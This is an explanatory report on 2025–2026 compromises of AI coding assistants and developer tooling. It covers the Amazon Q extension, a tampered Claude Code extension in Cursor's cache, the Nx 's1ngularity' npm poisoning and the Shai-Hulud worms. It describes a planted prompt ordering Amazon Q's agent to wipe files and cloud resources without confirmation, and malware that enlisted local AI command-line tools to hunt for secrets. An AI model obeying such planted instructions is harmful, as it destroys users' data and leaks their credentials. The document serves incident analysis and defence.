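# Compromises of AI coding assistants and developer AI tools in 2025

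## How malicious code was put into the assistants themselves

A coding assistant, an AI tool that suggests or writes code, usually reaches developers as an extension, a package that adds features to a code editor such as Microsoft's VS Code. The extension's development pipeline consists of a source repository, an automated build that tests and packages the code, and a marketplace from which editors fetch new versions, often automatically. Anyone who can change the code at one of these points gets it onto the machine of every developer who takes the next update. One attacker did this to Amazon's assistant in July 2025 and another did it to a copy of Anthropic's in October 2026, both without having to trick a language model to get in.

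### From a pull request to a release

Amazon Q Developer is the coding assistant of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The source code of its VS Code extension is in a public GitHub repository, where anyone may submit a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers can accept or refuse. AWS had connected this repository to CodeBuild, its automated build service.

CodeBuild needs a GitHub token, a secret string that lets its holder act on the repository. It uses the token to fetch the code and to register the triggers that start later builds, and the token stays in the build environment's memory while a build runs. This is risky when CodeBuild builds a stranger's pull request, because building a project runs the project's own scripts. Whoever writes the pull request therefore decides what the build runs, and the build can start before any maintainer has read the request.

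Researchers at the Institute of Information Engineering of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported to AWS that code in such a build could read the token out of memory. AWS investigated and found that an attacker had already used the technique to take the tokens for two repositories, according to its security bulletin AWS-2025-016, *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (2025). The repositories were the AWS Toolkit for Visual Studio Code, which contains the Amazon Q extension, and the AWS SDK for .NET, a library for programs that use Amazon's cloud.

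The stolen token could write as well as read, so the attacker could commit code directly to the repository, with no pull request for a maintainer to review. AWS acknowledged that the token was "inappropriately scoped" in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), bulletin AWS-2025-015. It assigned the incident CVE-2025-8217, a public identifier for a disclosed software vulnerability.

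Most of what is known about the attacker's use of the token comes from Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity. He used GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity, to piece together the events in Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. On the morning of Sunday 13 July (times are UTC), an account called lkmanka58 posted a jeering complaint on the repository's issue page. The changes to the repository came that evening and took a little over an hour. First, a different account, atonaamz, added a file to the project's scripts folder and described it as a backup. Bargury found nothing wrong with this version of the file. A quarter of an hour later, the project's own automation account created a tag, a label that marks a particular state of the code, named "stability". Then lkmanka58 overwrote the backup file with a version that contained the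 malicious prompt, and twenty minutes later added a downloader to the script that packages the extension.

The attacker split the malicious code between those two commits. The prompt was stored under the tag and never entered the main branch, the version of the code that developers work on and look at every day. The main branch received only the downloader, a short addition to a packaging script that fetched the file from the tag and unpacked it among the extension's source files. The downloader acted only during production builds. Test builds compiled clean code, so no test could have failed because of the downloader.

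The attacker also gave the downloader's commit the same description as an earlier, unrelated commit by atonaamz. Bargury listed two questions as unsolved: whether atonaamz was an innocent developer whose work served as cover, and who had prompted the automation account to create the tag. He told the technology news site The Stack that the attacker had studied the build scripts, watched what normal activity looked like and waited for a Sunday.

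Four days later, on 17 July at 20:29, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of the extension with the malicious code inside. AWS said the release had "automatically included" the commit, which suggests that once the code was in the main branch, no further human review was required before release.

### What the prompt was for, and why it did nothing

The planted file was a small piece of program code that included instructions in English. The attacker replaced a harmless debugging command with one that started the Amazon Q command-line tool, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands by itself. The attacker's settings let the agent use all its tools without asking the user, and the English text served as its instructions. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the report that made the affair public, quoted the opening, which directed the agent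 to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete both local files and cloud resources.

The prompt's cloud instructions put more than the laptop at risk. People who install an AWS extension often have AWS credentials on the same machine, and an agent with those credentials could delete servers and data stored in their AWS account. Corey Quinn, a well-known AWS commentator quoted by The Stack, noted that the prompt also told the agent to record its deletions in a log file on the machine it was erasing.

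This is a strange design for malware. A few lines of ordinary script would delete a home folder more reliably than an AI agent, which might refuse, misunderstand or be missing, since the command required a command-line tool that users had to install separately. The design makes more sense as a demonstration. The attacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater", and that the same access would have allowed far worse. There is little reason to doubt the second claim, since someone who can put a deletion order into an official release can put a quiet backdoor there instead, as Bargury pointed out at the time. The backdoor would not have needed the victim's AI tool.

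As far as anyone has shown, an error in the attacker's code kept it from deleting anything. Accounts differ on whether the code ran. AWS wrote that it went out with the extension but "was unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error". *CodeBreach*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in January 2026, agreed that a typo had stopped the payload but said that it "did execute on end users' machines". The Stack also reported that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' computers, and thought the error was probably deliberate.

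These versions can all be true if the code had two stages. The extension may have loaded and run the added code, which tried to start the agent with a malformed command that failed before the agent received its instructions. "Did not execute" would then refer to the deletion, and "did execute" to the code meant to trigger it. This is a reconstruction, because AWS's bulletin does not specify where the error was, but it fits what observers reported from customers' machines. It also makes the failure less reassuring. If Wiz is right, the attacker had already done the hard part, running code of their choosing on other people's computers, and the attacker's own mistake or restraint protected those people, not any Amazon control.

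AWS also said that the error had prevented changes to any customer environment. Quinn objected that AWS could not know this, because the only record of a deletion would have been that log file on the customer's own disk, and Amazon could not search the temporary folders of everyone who had installed 1.84.0. Quinn was right that Amazon lacked evidence from customers' machines, but AWS said it had inspected the code, which would be enough to show that nothing was deleted if the command could not start. The stronger objection is that AWS did not publish its analysis, so outsiders could not tell whether the command failed in the same way on every operating system. None of the critics named a customer who had lost anything.

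### The missing pull request and the date of the repair

The attacker claimed to have submitted a pull request in late June and received "admin credentials on a silver platter", a phrase Bargury quoted from the 404 Media article. Bargury searched GH Archive and found no activity by lkmanka58 on the repository in June. In a follow-up on his blog, mbgsec, he added that he had found no deleted pull requests from that month either. He did find that on 13 June the account had created its own repository named code_whisperer, after Amazon's former name for the assistant, and had tried from there to assume a role in an AWS account, so the person behind it was probing Amazon's systems a month before the attack. The code in that repository can no longer be examined because the account and its contents have disappeared from GitHub.

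AWS's bulletin on CodeBuild later confirmed that the token leaked through a pull request, as the attacker had said, but it gave neither a date for the theft nor an account name. The simplest explanation is that the pull request came from a different account and still looks innocent. According to The Stack, attackers who exploit this kind of weakness can withdraw the harmful change as soon as the automated build has run, so later reviewers see an ordinary proposal. The June date therefore remains unconfirmed, but Bargury's search, which found nothing, does not refute it.

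If the date is right, the attacker held write access for two weeks or more before the commits of 13 July. Through The Stack, Bargury asked AWS five questions, most of them about that period: when the attacker took the tokens, whether the tokens reached other AWS repositories, how long and where the CodeBuild weakness had existed, what AWS had asked GitHub to delete, and how AWS had spotted the theft. His own research suggested to him that the weakness went well beyond the two repositories AWS had named.

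The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be removing public traces of the incident, including pull requests and other activity by the attacker. Removing malicious material is normal and justified, but without a full post-mortem from AWS, outsiders had only those traces to check the company's account against. Bargury was able to find as much as he did because GH Archive had kept the commit identifiers, and GitHub still shows a commit to someone who has its identifier after the branch or tag is gone.

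Timestamps establish more of the chronology for the code's removal. At 23:21 on 18 July, a pull request removed the downloader from the main branch. Three people reviewed it, which Bargury found unusual after looking at earlier and later pull requests. The clean version, 1.85.0, was released at 03:58 on 19 July. Some press reports dated it to 24 July. The most likely source of that date is AWS's bulletin recommending version 1.85.0, which was published at 6 p.m. Pacific time on 23 July, when it was already 24 July in Europe. Bargury's date of 19 July is better evidence because it comes from the release record.

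How one judges AWS's conduct depends on when it released the clean version, 1.85.0. Had the release come on 24 July, AWS would have learned of the problem, fixed it and told the public within about a day. Bargury dates the release to 19 July. AWS wrote that it first identified the malicious commit, then revoked the credentials and removed the code, and only afterwards released 1.85.0, so on Bargury's dates it knew of the problem by 18 July at the latest. 404 Media published its story at 14:02 on 23 July, and AWS issued its bulletin about eleven hours later. On that timeline, the fixed version had been available for more than four days before AWS publicly warned about the compromised one.

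One possible excuse for AWS's silence is that the weakness in CodeBuild existed in every region where AWS offers the service, and a frank account of the Amazon Q incident would have alerted other attackers to it before protections were ready. AWS had added some protections by 25 July, when it published the CodeBuild bulletin. Neither bulletin gives this reason, and it covers only part of the silence, because AWS could have asked people to stop using version 1.84.0 without revealing how the code had got in. It made that request on 23 July and extended it to "any forked or derivative copies", which no automatic update from Amazon would have reached.

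Version 1.84.0 was the current release for about 31 hours, close to Quinn's "roughly two days". The late warning probably did users no harm, because the payload did not work. A working backdoor would have given an attacker four days of access before the warning, while the machines' owners had no reason to check them.

### CodeBreach: the same door, a month later

AWS had added protection against memory dumps in the more restricted of CodeBuild's build modes, but it warned in its 25 July bulletin that a build runs contributors' code, which has "access to anything the build environment has access to". It therefore recommended that customers stop automatically building pull requests from untrusted contributors, for example by using a filter that lets only approved GitHub users start a build.

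The Amazon Q incident prompted researchers at Wiz to check whether organisations used that filter correctly, starting with AWS. Seven of the company's repositories had public CodeBuild pages that showed their settings, and four of these repositories were active and built pull requests. All four had the filter switched on, but it was defective in each.

The filter compares a GitHub account's numeric identifier with a pattern written by the project's maintainers. AWS's patterns listed the right numbers but lacked the two characters needed to require an exact match. An account therefore passed if its number merely contained an approved one. A project that trusted user 123456 would also have trusted user 991234567. GitHub numbers its accounts in sequence, so new accounts eventually receive numbers that contain older ones. Maintainers who joined early have identifiers of six or seven digits, while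 new accounts have nine, and GitHub assigns around 200,000 new numbers a day. Wiz estimated that a new number containing any given six-digit identifier came up about every five days.

The researchers obtained an account whose number passed the filter for the AWS SDK for JavaScript, then submitted a pull request that fixed a real bug and contained hidden code. When the build started, the hidden code read a GitHub token from the build's memory. A protection AWS had added after the Amazon Q incident should have prevented this, but it did not cover one process in the build environment that also had the token in its memory.

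This token also had more permissions than it needed. It belonged to the automation account that publishes new versions of the SDK, and the researchers could use it to make their own GitHub user an administrator of the repository. It also gave them control of several related repositories, three of them private. They stopped there and reported their findings on 25 August 2025. AWS corrected the filters and revoked the token within two days, and extended the memory protection in September. Wiz and AWS both disclosed the problem publicly on 15 January 2026.

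Wiz found the JavaScript SDK in 66 percent of the cloud environments it analysed, and the AWS web console, through which customers manage their accounts, also loads it. New versions are released weekly. A malicious commit just before a release, as in the Amazon Q attack, would have spread much further than one in a coding assistant's extension could. Wiz, which sells cloud security and has an interest in large numbers, emphasised a threat to every AWS account, but nobody carried out such an attack. AWS reported in *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) that its logs showed no other party using the flaw and that no improper code had entered any of the four repositories. Even so, the researchers had shown that they could take the last step before publication, starting with no privileges.

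The two companies disagree about where the fault lay. AWS described the faulty patterns as mistakes in four particular projects "and not an issue in the CodeBuild service itself". That is narrowly correct, since the service applied the patterns as written. But AWS's own employees maintained all four projects and got the pattern wrong in each, which suggests that the mistake was easy to make. Wiz emphasized the tokens, which CodeBuild keeps in the build's memory by default. Its researchers warned that even the extended protection would not stop an attacker who could gain higher privileges on the build machine. AWS seems to have accepted part of this, because it added a setting that holds a build until a maintainer approves it.

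CodeBreach is evidence that AWS did not fully fix the problem behind the Amazon Q attack. In late July, AWS knew the technique used in that attack and wrote sound guidance for others. A month later, four of its own repositories were open to nearly the same attack, because the filter meant to keep strangers out of the build was inexact and the memory protection behind it was incomplete.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

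Fifteen months after the Amazon Q release, an attacker delivered a malicious version of a coding assistant without touching its repository or builds. The assistant was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can be used through an extension for VS Code and editors derived from it. Cursor, an AI code editor derived from VS Code, runs its own extension marketplace. It gets the extensions from Open VSX, a public registry that several such editors share, and serves users copies from a cache. On 29 October 2026, some of the cached copies of the Claude Code extension were not the ones Anthropic had made.

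Two weeks later, Cursor explained how the attacker had reached the marketplace cache in *An update on our recent security incident*. Cursor had given Fireworks, an outside company it used for training and running AI models, a key to a storage area containing records of coding-agent sessions. Most of the records were from 2025, and they were permitted for use in training. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker copied the records, a few of which contained unredacted credentials. The attacker used these to get into some of the online services Cursor uses internally, and found archived source code, customer support data and more credentials, including one that opened the marketplace cache.

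Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks discovered one breach on October 6 and blamed a well-known criminal group with financial motives. On October 23, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used that access to reach Fireworks' own systems. Cursor's account does not link its key to either breach.

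This attack began with credentials saved in records of coding sessions, a step with no counterpart in the Amazon Q case. Developers show coding agents files, settings and error messages, which sometimes contain passwords or keys. If the tool's maker keeps a record of the session to train models, those secrets stay in it. According to Cursor, fewer than 0.01 percent of its customers had credentials exposed this way, but the records held enough for an attacker to get from a supplier's storage to the extensions on people's machines.

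None of this was clear on the day, and the early reports implicated the wrong company. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), published on the morning of 30 October, reported that the official extension had been compromised and that the malicious version was on Open VSX. It also raised the possibility that an Anthropic employee's publishing account was to blame. An executive of another security company, Phorion, said that the version had come from Anthropic's official account on the Cursor marketplace. The anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), which compared the early coverage, included a reply from an Anthropic staff member quoted in The Register. He wrote that neither Anthropic's systems nor its employees' laptops had been compromised, and that someone with access to Cursor's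 marketplace had uploaded a copy that Anthropic had neither built nor published.

Cursor's later account supports him on every point. It states that Anthropic did not publish the copy, that no vulnerability in Anthropic's product played a part, and that Open VSX never carried the malware. Phorion had by then withdrawn its own reference to Open VSX. The confusion is understandable, because a package swapped inside the cache would still have appeared under the name of its verified publisher, so checking the publisher would not have revealed the swap. Reviewing Anthropic's source code would not have revealed it either, whereas the Amazon Q downloader was in a public repository for four days before it shipped.

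The tampered copies were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, a little over eleven hours. Cursor's *Security notice*, dated the same day, named version 2.1.313, and the company added 2.1.312 a day later. It said at most 5,000 users were affected, counting everyone who requested those versions from the cache, but did not say how many machines ran the malicious code. Many of these users would not have had to do anything to receive it, because Cursor updates extensions automatically unless the user turns this off.

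Unlike the Amazon Q payload, this one at least partly worked. OpenSourceMalware found that the package was identical to the genuine one, including the official Claude Code program inside it, except for 66 lines at the start of the main file. These lines ran as soon as the extension loaded. They collected the computer's name, the username, the operating system, the public IP address, the email address in the user's Git configuration and the names of environment variables, and sent them unencrypted to the attacker's server. Environment variables often hold secrets, but the code did not take their values. To give the attacker permanent access, the code also added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in over SSH, the standard protocol for controlling a computer remotely. It tried to turn on the machine's SSH service and installed background scripts that tried about once a minute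 to connect back to the attacker.

The backdoor did not open on most machines, because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which an editor extension normally lacks. Cursor also mentioned errors in the malicious code and concluded that the attacker could not have logged in to these machines. That reasoning seems sound where SSH was already off, but some developers keep it on, and the missing administrator rights would have protected them less. Cursor advised anyone affected to replace all credentials accessible from the machine, because although little was stolen in the first few seconds, the attacker might have stolen more later through the backdoor.

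This payload did not call an AI model. Claude Code was useful to the attacker because thousands of developers had already installed it and their editors would update it automatically. A newer version, 2.1.314, was out within hours, but according to the anoni.net report, updating to it did not remove the attacker's key or background scripts from the machine. Cursor therefore published clean-up scripts for macOS and Windows and had the hosting company take the attacker's server offline.

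## How the Nx packages were poisoned and what the stolen credentials led to

Nx is an open-source build system for testing and packaging large JavaScript projects. Counts of its weekly installs from npm, the public package registry for JavaScript, range from four to six million. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx to npm. Unlike the Amazon Q and Claude Code attackers, this one tampered with an ordinary package. The malware then tried to make coding assistants already on victims' machines search for files. The attacker got in much as the Amazon attacker did, through a stranger's pull request that started an automated build with more access than it needed.

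### Three settings that exposed the publishing token

Nx builds and publishes its packages with GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated build service. A workflow file defines the commands each automated job runs and the event that starts it. Nx's publishing workflow used an npm token that let anyone holding it release new versions of the packages. The team stored the token as a GitHub secret, which workflows running in outsiders' copies of the repository could not access. *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's post-mortem for the Nx team, lists three conditions that together let an outsider get the token.

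One was a workflow, added on 21 August, that checked whether pull request titles followed the project's format. It pasted each title into a shell command that printed it. The shell, the program that runs typed commands, processed the maintainers' text and a stranger's in the same way, so it would run any command contained in a title.

This kind of mistake is old and common, and it would have done little harm if the workflow had used GitHub's ordinary pull request trigger. Under that trigger, a job started by an outsider can read the repository but cannot change it or see its secrets. Nx used a different trigger, `pull_request_target`, which runs the job in the project's own repository with that repository's permissions. Projects use it for tasks that need write access, such as labelling or commenting on outsiders' pull requests. GitHub warns of the danger in its documentation, and the Nx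 team admitted missing the warning.

The repository's default permissions made this worse. GitHub gives every job a temporary token for the repository, and for years that token had both read and write access by default. In February 2023 GitHub made read-only the default for new repositories but did not change existing ones, and Nx still had the old setting.

The last condition was that people could start the publishing workflow by hand, an option the team had turned on to publish test versions from pull requests. The same option lets a program with a write-permission token start the workflow through GitHub's API, and the title-checking job had such a token.

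None of the three looks alarming on its own. When the team learned that titles could run commands, it did not see how an attacker could get any secrets, because the title workflow had none. But that workflow could start another one that did.

For *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025), Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer and open-source maintainer, looked for the attacker's first point of entry in 18 cases. He traced five of them, including Nx, to `pull_request_target` or a similar trigger, as many as he traced to phishing. He concluded that projects should never use `pull_request_target`. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) reports that in October researchers found a similar flaw in two other popular npm projects, cross-fetch and GraphQL-JS.

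### Why the fix on the main branch was not enough

The Nx team had a warning five days before the malicious releases. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, carries a copy of the team's security advisory, which includes a timeline in US Eastern time. The team merged the title workflow at 4:31 p.m. on 21 August. A little over six hours later, someone pointed out on X that it contained an injection flaw. The team noticed the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour. It also switched on a code scanner, which reported nothing critical.

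Removing the vulnerable workflow from the main branch did not work, because for `pull_request_target` GitHub took the workflow file from the branch that the pull request proposed to change, and whoever submits a pull request chooses that branch. Other Nx branches still had the vulnerable file and were "outdated" only in that nobody had applied the fix to them. An attacker only had to direct the pull request to one of these branches. GitHub Security Lab later identified two, one for maintaining version 21.4 and one for the project's website. They had presumably picked up the workflow during the less than a day it was on the main branch.

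Valsorda's survey also includes the Kong Ingress Controller, where, as with Nx, an attacker used a workflow that the maintainers had fixed elsewhere but left unfixed on an old branch. He noted that GitHub addressed the underlying problem in November 2025. Before then, maintainers had to know about it and fix each branch separately.

Gooding (2025), in *Nx Investigation Reveals GitHub Actions Workflow Exploit Led to npm Token Theft*, reported that the security researcher Adnan Khan wrote the post on X. She argued that his explanation of how to steal an npm token gave attackers a head start but also put useful pressure on Nx to act. The attack came three days after the post, which fits her argument, but nobody has shown that the attacker read it. The attacker could have found the flaw without it, because the workflow was in a public repository and anyone could search for this well-known mistake.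 By Gooding's account, the post described the route to the npm token, so the Nx team had the information it needed to see that more than the title workflow was at risk. The team did not trace the whole route in its review, which it later called cursory.

### From the stolen token to the malicious releases

The attacker stole the npm token within minutes on 24 August. At 4:50 p.m., the attacker committed a change that would make the publishing process send the token to an outside web address. At 5:04 p.m., a pull request appeared with a command in its title. The title workflow ran the command, which used the job's GitHub token to start the publishing workflow with the attacker's changes. By 5:11 p.m., someone had deleted the record of that run. The pull request has disappeared too, and the team reconstructed these events from GitHub's audit logs.

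Nx had protected its main branch against direct changes, and that protection held. But unlike the attacker at Amazon, the Nx attacker did not have to change the product's source code, because the npm token was enough to publish packages from anywhere.

After two days with no visible activity, the attacker published the first malicious versions directly to npm at 6:32 p.m. on 26 August. Nx required maintainers to use two-factor authentication to log in, but not to publish with a token. Unlike recent genuine versions, the malicious ones lacked provenance, a signed record of which repository and build produced a package, but npm still let people install them. The team later concluded from the missing provenance that the packages had not come from its own build.

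Over the next two hours the attacker released eight versions of the main `nx` package and poisoned seven supporting packages. The `nx` versions were in both the 20 and 21 series, so they could also reach projects that had not yet moved to 21. A user reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30 p.m., and the attacker published two more versions seven minutes later. A team member first saw the report at 9:58 p.m.

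Reports of how long the packages were live differ because they stop the clock at different events.

| Event | US Eastern time | Time since first release |
|---|---|---|
| npm removes the malicious versions of `nx` and most of the other packages | 10:44 p.m., 26 August | 4 h 12 min |
| All npm tokens able to publish Nx packages cease to work | 11:57 p.m., 26 August | 5 h 25 min |
| npm removes the last two packages, `@nx/key` and `@nx/enterprise-cloud` | 6:20 a.m., 27 August | 11 h 48 min |

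Strumpflohner's figure of four hours measures the time until the first of these events. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, an analysis by the security company StepSecurity, wrote that the versions stayed up for just over five hours, but his own timeline shows that npm removed most of them after four. His longer figure measures the time until the attacker lost access. Four hours is therefore right for `nx` itself, the package that nearly all victims installed, but two minor packages stayed up for almost twelve.

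Victims kept appearing for longer than these figures suggest. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches public code for leaked secrets, saw new repositories of stolen data until 15:36 on 27 August. It did not give the time zone, but even on the earliest plausible reading, that was more than ten hours after npm removed the main packages. Companies often keep their own copies of npm packages, and developers' machines cache them, so removing a version from npm does not remove those copies. The advisory asked operators of internal registries to delete the malicious versions themselves.

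### What the malware took and where it put it

The malicious packages contained an install script, which runs automatically when a package is installed, so it ran even if the developer never used Nx. The script exited immediately on Windows, and GitGuardian found that 85 percent of the infected systems ran macOS.

Ordinary program code did the most productive part of the theft. It copied the machine's environment variables, along with the computer's name and operating system. It ran GitHub's command-line tool to get the user's GitHub token, which the tool gives to any program the user runs. It also read the npm configuration file, which can contain a token for publishing packages. The malware used whatever AI command-line tools the victim had installed to search for other files, such as cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys.

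The malware then used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account, with a name beginning "s1ngularity-repository", and uploaded the stolen data there. The attack is usually called s1ngularity after these repositories. The data was encoded but not encrypted, so anyone who found the file could read it.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* pointed out that by using public GitHub repositories, the attacker needed no servers of their own, which investigators could have traced or shut down. The free web service that had received the npm token accepted only 100 messages from an anonymous user, too few for an attack on this scale. But the repositories also exposed the stolen data to anyone on the internet. GitHub began hiding them at 5:05 a.m. on 27 August, ten and a half hours after the first release.

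The malware also added a shutdown command to the files that run whenever a user opens a terminal. Kurmi described this as sabotage that would try to switch the machine off each time. The command first asked for the user's password, so the machine shut down only if the user typed it. The password prompt must have made some victims suspicious, which makes the command a strange addition to a program meant to steal credentials.

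Some people lost data without choosing to install the new version, or even having a project that used Nx. They had Nx Console, an extension that adds Nx features to VS Code. When the editor started, recent versions of the extension checked the current version of `nx` by downloading and installing it, so opening the editor between 6:37 and 10:44 p.m. on 26 August was enough to run the malware. The extension contained nothing malicious and came from its genuine publisher, but it made thousands of editors automatically download a package that developers might otherwise install only occasionally. The team released a version of the extension without the check the next morning.

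### Three phases of exposure

Wiz divided what followed into three phases. In the first, on 26 and 27 August, the malware published secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users. This figure counts only people whose data reached GitHub. The malware needed a GitHub token to create a repository, so an unknown number of others ran it and had their data collected on disk but never uploaded.

GitGuardian examined the repositories independently and found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of them, close to Wiz's total of over 2,000. Most were credentials for GitHub, npm, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI. About half still worked when GitGuardian tested them.

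GitHub tokens lasted longest and were the most useful to an attacker. Wiz found that nearly 90 percent of the leaked tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, more than a day after GitHub had taken the repositories down, and almost 80 percent still worked on the evening of the 29th. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, and by the evening of the 30th roughly 5 percent still worked. Hiding the repositories had kept new visitors out but did not affect copies that people had already made.

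One reason for the delay was that many employers did not know they had been exposed. The malware had created the repositories in developers' personal accounts, outside the logs that a company's security staff can see. Nx left warnings in the repositories, which the developers might read but their employers would not. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations directly, and most said they had not heard of their exposure before.

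The second phase began on 28 August, while most of the tokens still worked. Attackers used the tokens to rename private repositories and make them public. Wiz counted over 6,700 such repositories from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organisations. One organisation had more than 700 repositories exposed. Kurmi reported that the attackers also copied organisations' repositories into the accounts of compromised users, so an organisation that made its originals private again could still have public copies.

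GitGuardian's count for this phase is much higher, at 10,767 repositories. It based the count on the public notices that GitHub generates when a repository changes from private to public, which would also include repositories that were visible only briefly. Wiz gave its own number as a minimum, so the two do not strictly conflict, though neither company has explained the gap. Developers often leave passwords in private repositories that they expect only colleagues to see. GitGuardian found 82,901 secrets in 2,399 of the exposed repositories. Of these secrets, 11,168 were valid, about ten times as many as it had found in the first phase.

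GitHub would probably have prevented most of this if it had cancelled the tokens on 27 August, when it hid the first repositories. Mass cancellation locks developers and automated jobs out of their own projects without notice, but by 28 August the harm from waiting was clear.

In the third phase, which began on the evening of 31 August, the attacker used two compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation. GitHub had cancelled nearly all the leaked tokens by then. The repositories' names ended in "_bak", a common abbreviation for "backup", so the attacker may have been publishing copies taken earlier.

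### UNC6426: from an editor update to a destroyed production system

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes how an intruder used one leaked token to get into an unnamed company's cloud. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated the breach. Google labeled the intruder UNC6426, a designation for activity it has not tied to a known group, and tracked it separately from whoever poisoned the Nx packages.

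The breach began when an employee opened a code editor that had Nx Console installed. The extension fetched the malicious package, and the malware stole the employee's GitHub personal access token and published it in a repository named "s1ngularity-repository-1". Someone used the token to access the company's GitHub the same day. This token was the first case of excess permission, because it gave access to the company's wider GitHub environment and not only the employee's current projects. Google recommended tokens that expire quickly and give access only to specific repositories.

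Google withheld the dates to protect its client, but the repository's name narrows them down. According to Wiz, only the last two malicious versions, 20.12.0 and 21.8.0, created names ending in "-1". The attacker released both at 8:37 p.m. on 26 August and npm removed them at 10:44 p.m., so the employee most likely opened the editor in those two hours. (Google's date of 24 August for the Nx compromise is the day on which the attacker stole the npm token.)

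Two days after the infection, UNC6426 explored the company's GitHub with Nord Stream, a tool that extracts secrets from automated builds by adding its own builds. This gave the attackers the credentials of a service account, an account used for automated jobs. Google did not say which setting was at fault. The method works only if a token can add a build that can read stored secrets, so the company had evidently let a developer's token do this without a second person's approval.

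UNC6426 then moved from GitHub into Amazon's cloud. Like many companies, the victim used OpenID Connect instead of storing a permanent AWS key in its build service. Under this standard, GitHub confirms a build's identity and AWS issues credentials that expire after a short time. This is safer because there is no lasting key to steal, but anyone who can act as the build can also request credentials. UNC6426 did so through the service account and received the rights of a role that the company used to deploy software to its production systems. The trust between the two services was too broad because it let a compromised GitHub account take on a production role.

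That role deployed software through CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates cloud resources from a template. It could also create new roles and set their permissions, which it did not need to do. Less than 72 hours after the employee opened the editor, UNC6426 submitted a template solely to create a role with full administrator rights. Google advised that if the deployment role only had to update existing systems, it should not have been able to create new sets of resources, let alone new administrators.

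With administrator access, UNC6426 copied files from the company's cloud storage, decrypted application keys and terminated production servers and databases. It renamed all the company's internal GitHub repositories to "s1ngularity-repository" followed by random characters and made them public, as happened to the victims in the second phase Wiz described. The company noticed on the third day and quickly removed the intruder. If the estimated starting date is right, the third day was around 29 August, when about four in five of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked.

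This is a single case chosen by a company that sells cloud security, so it cannot show how often a leaked Nx token led to anything comparable. But it is evidence that such an intrusion needs little malware. After the first theft, UNC6426 used GitHub and AWS's automated deployment functions, with permissions the victim company had granted, and did not have to break any software.

### The Shai-Hulud worms

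On 15 September 2025, less than three weeks after the Nx releases, malicious versions of several popular npm packages appeared. Their install script searched the machine for secrets with TruffleHog, a legitimate scanning tool, and published them in a GitHub repository named Shai-Hulud. If it found a GitHub token, it made private repositories public and added a workflow to steal secrets from every repository it could reach. If it found npm tokens, it published infected versions of every package those tokens could change. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) described this as the first successful self-spreading attack on npm. The Nx attacker had published each malicious version deliberately, but this worm spread on its own after its release.

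Wiz listed well over 100 infected packages. Researchers found far fewer people who had lost secrets than in the Nx attack. Wiz initially found 36 users with secrets in Shai-Hulud repositories and eight whose private repositories the worm had made public. The worm's workflow sent the stolen secrets to the same free web service that had received the Nx token, and the service disabled the address because of excessive traffic. Many of the secrets remained readable in GitHub's build logs.

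Several companies linked the worm to the Nx theft, and the evidence for part of that link is good. Wiz called the campaign "directly downstream" of the Nx compromise because the first infected packages included several whose owners were known victims. Almost 100 of the npm tokens leaked in the Nx attack, over 40 percent, still worked when Wiz published its review of that incident, so the attacker could have used them. A note accompanying an infographic, ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025), stated as fact that the attacker had used npm tokens from the Nx leak, but only as a suspicion that the attacker had also used stolen GitHub tokens to obtain npm tokens.

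It is much less certain that the same people were responsible. Datadog wrote that the group behind the Nx attack was "believed" to have carried out this one too. The use of the same tokens is not strong evidence for that, because the malware had put them on public GitHub pages for hours, and anyone who saw them that night could have used them. GitGuardian warned at the time that opportunists had probably taken copies.

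A second version of the worm was discovered on 24 November. It ran before installation had finished, and Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* cited a count of 800 infected packages, including popular ones from the software companies Zapier and Postman. According to CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*, it deleted all files in the user's home folder if it could not log in to GitHub or npm with stolen credentials. Faults in its code limited the damage, because it sometimes copied itself into a new package without the harmful part. Even so, Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) reported that new repositories of stolen data were still appearing more than six days later, longer than in either earlier attack. The argument from overlapping victims concerns the September worm. The November worm had the same name and method, which shows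 that someone had reused the design but not where the first stolen tokens came from.

Similar worms continued to appear in 2026. In August, Muncaster reported a new one in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026). The two billion figure measures the packages' popularity, not the number of machines infected. In October, a Shai-Hulud variant turned up in Tensorlake's npm package, which The Hacker News reported in *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

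### Nx Console becomes the target

Nx became a victim again in May 2026, this time through another project's poisoned package. Hsu's *Postmortem* traces the incident to 11 May, when an attacker published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. That attack also began with `pull_request_target`. An Nx contributor working on an outside project installed one of the versions 77 minutes after its release. The malware stole the contributor's token for GitHub's command-line tool, as the Nx malware had done to others nine months earlier, and was using it within 74 seconds.

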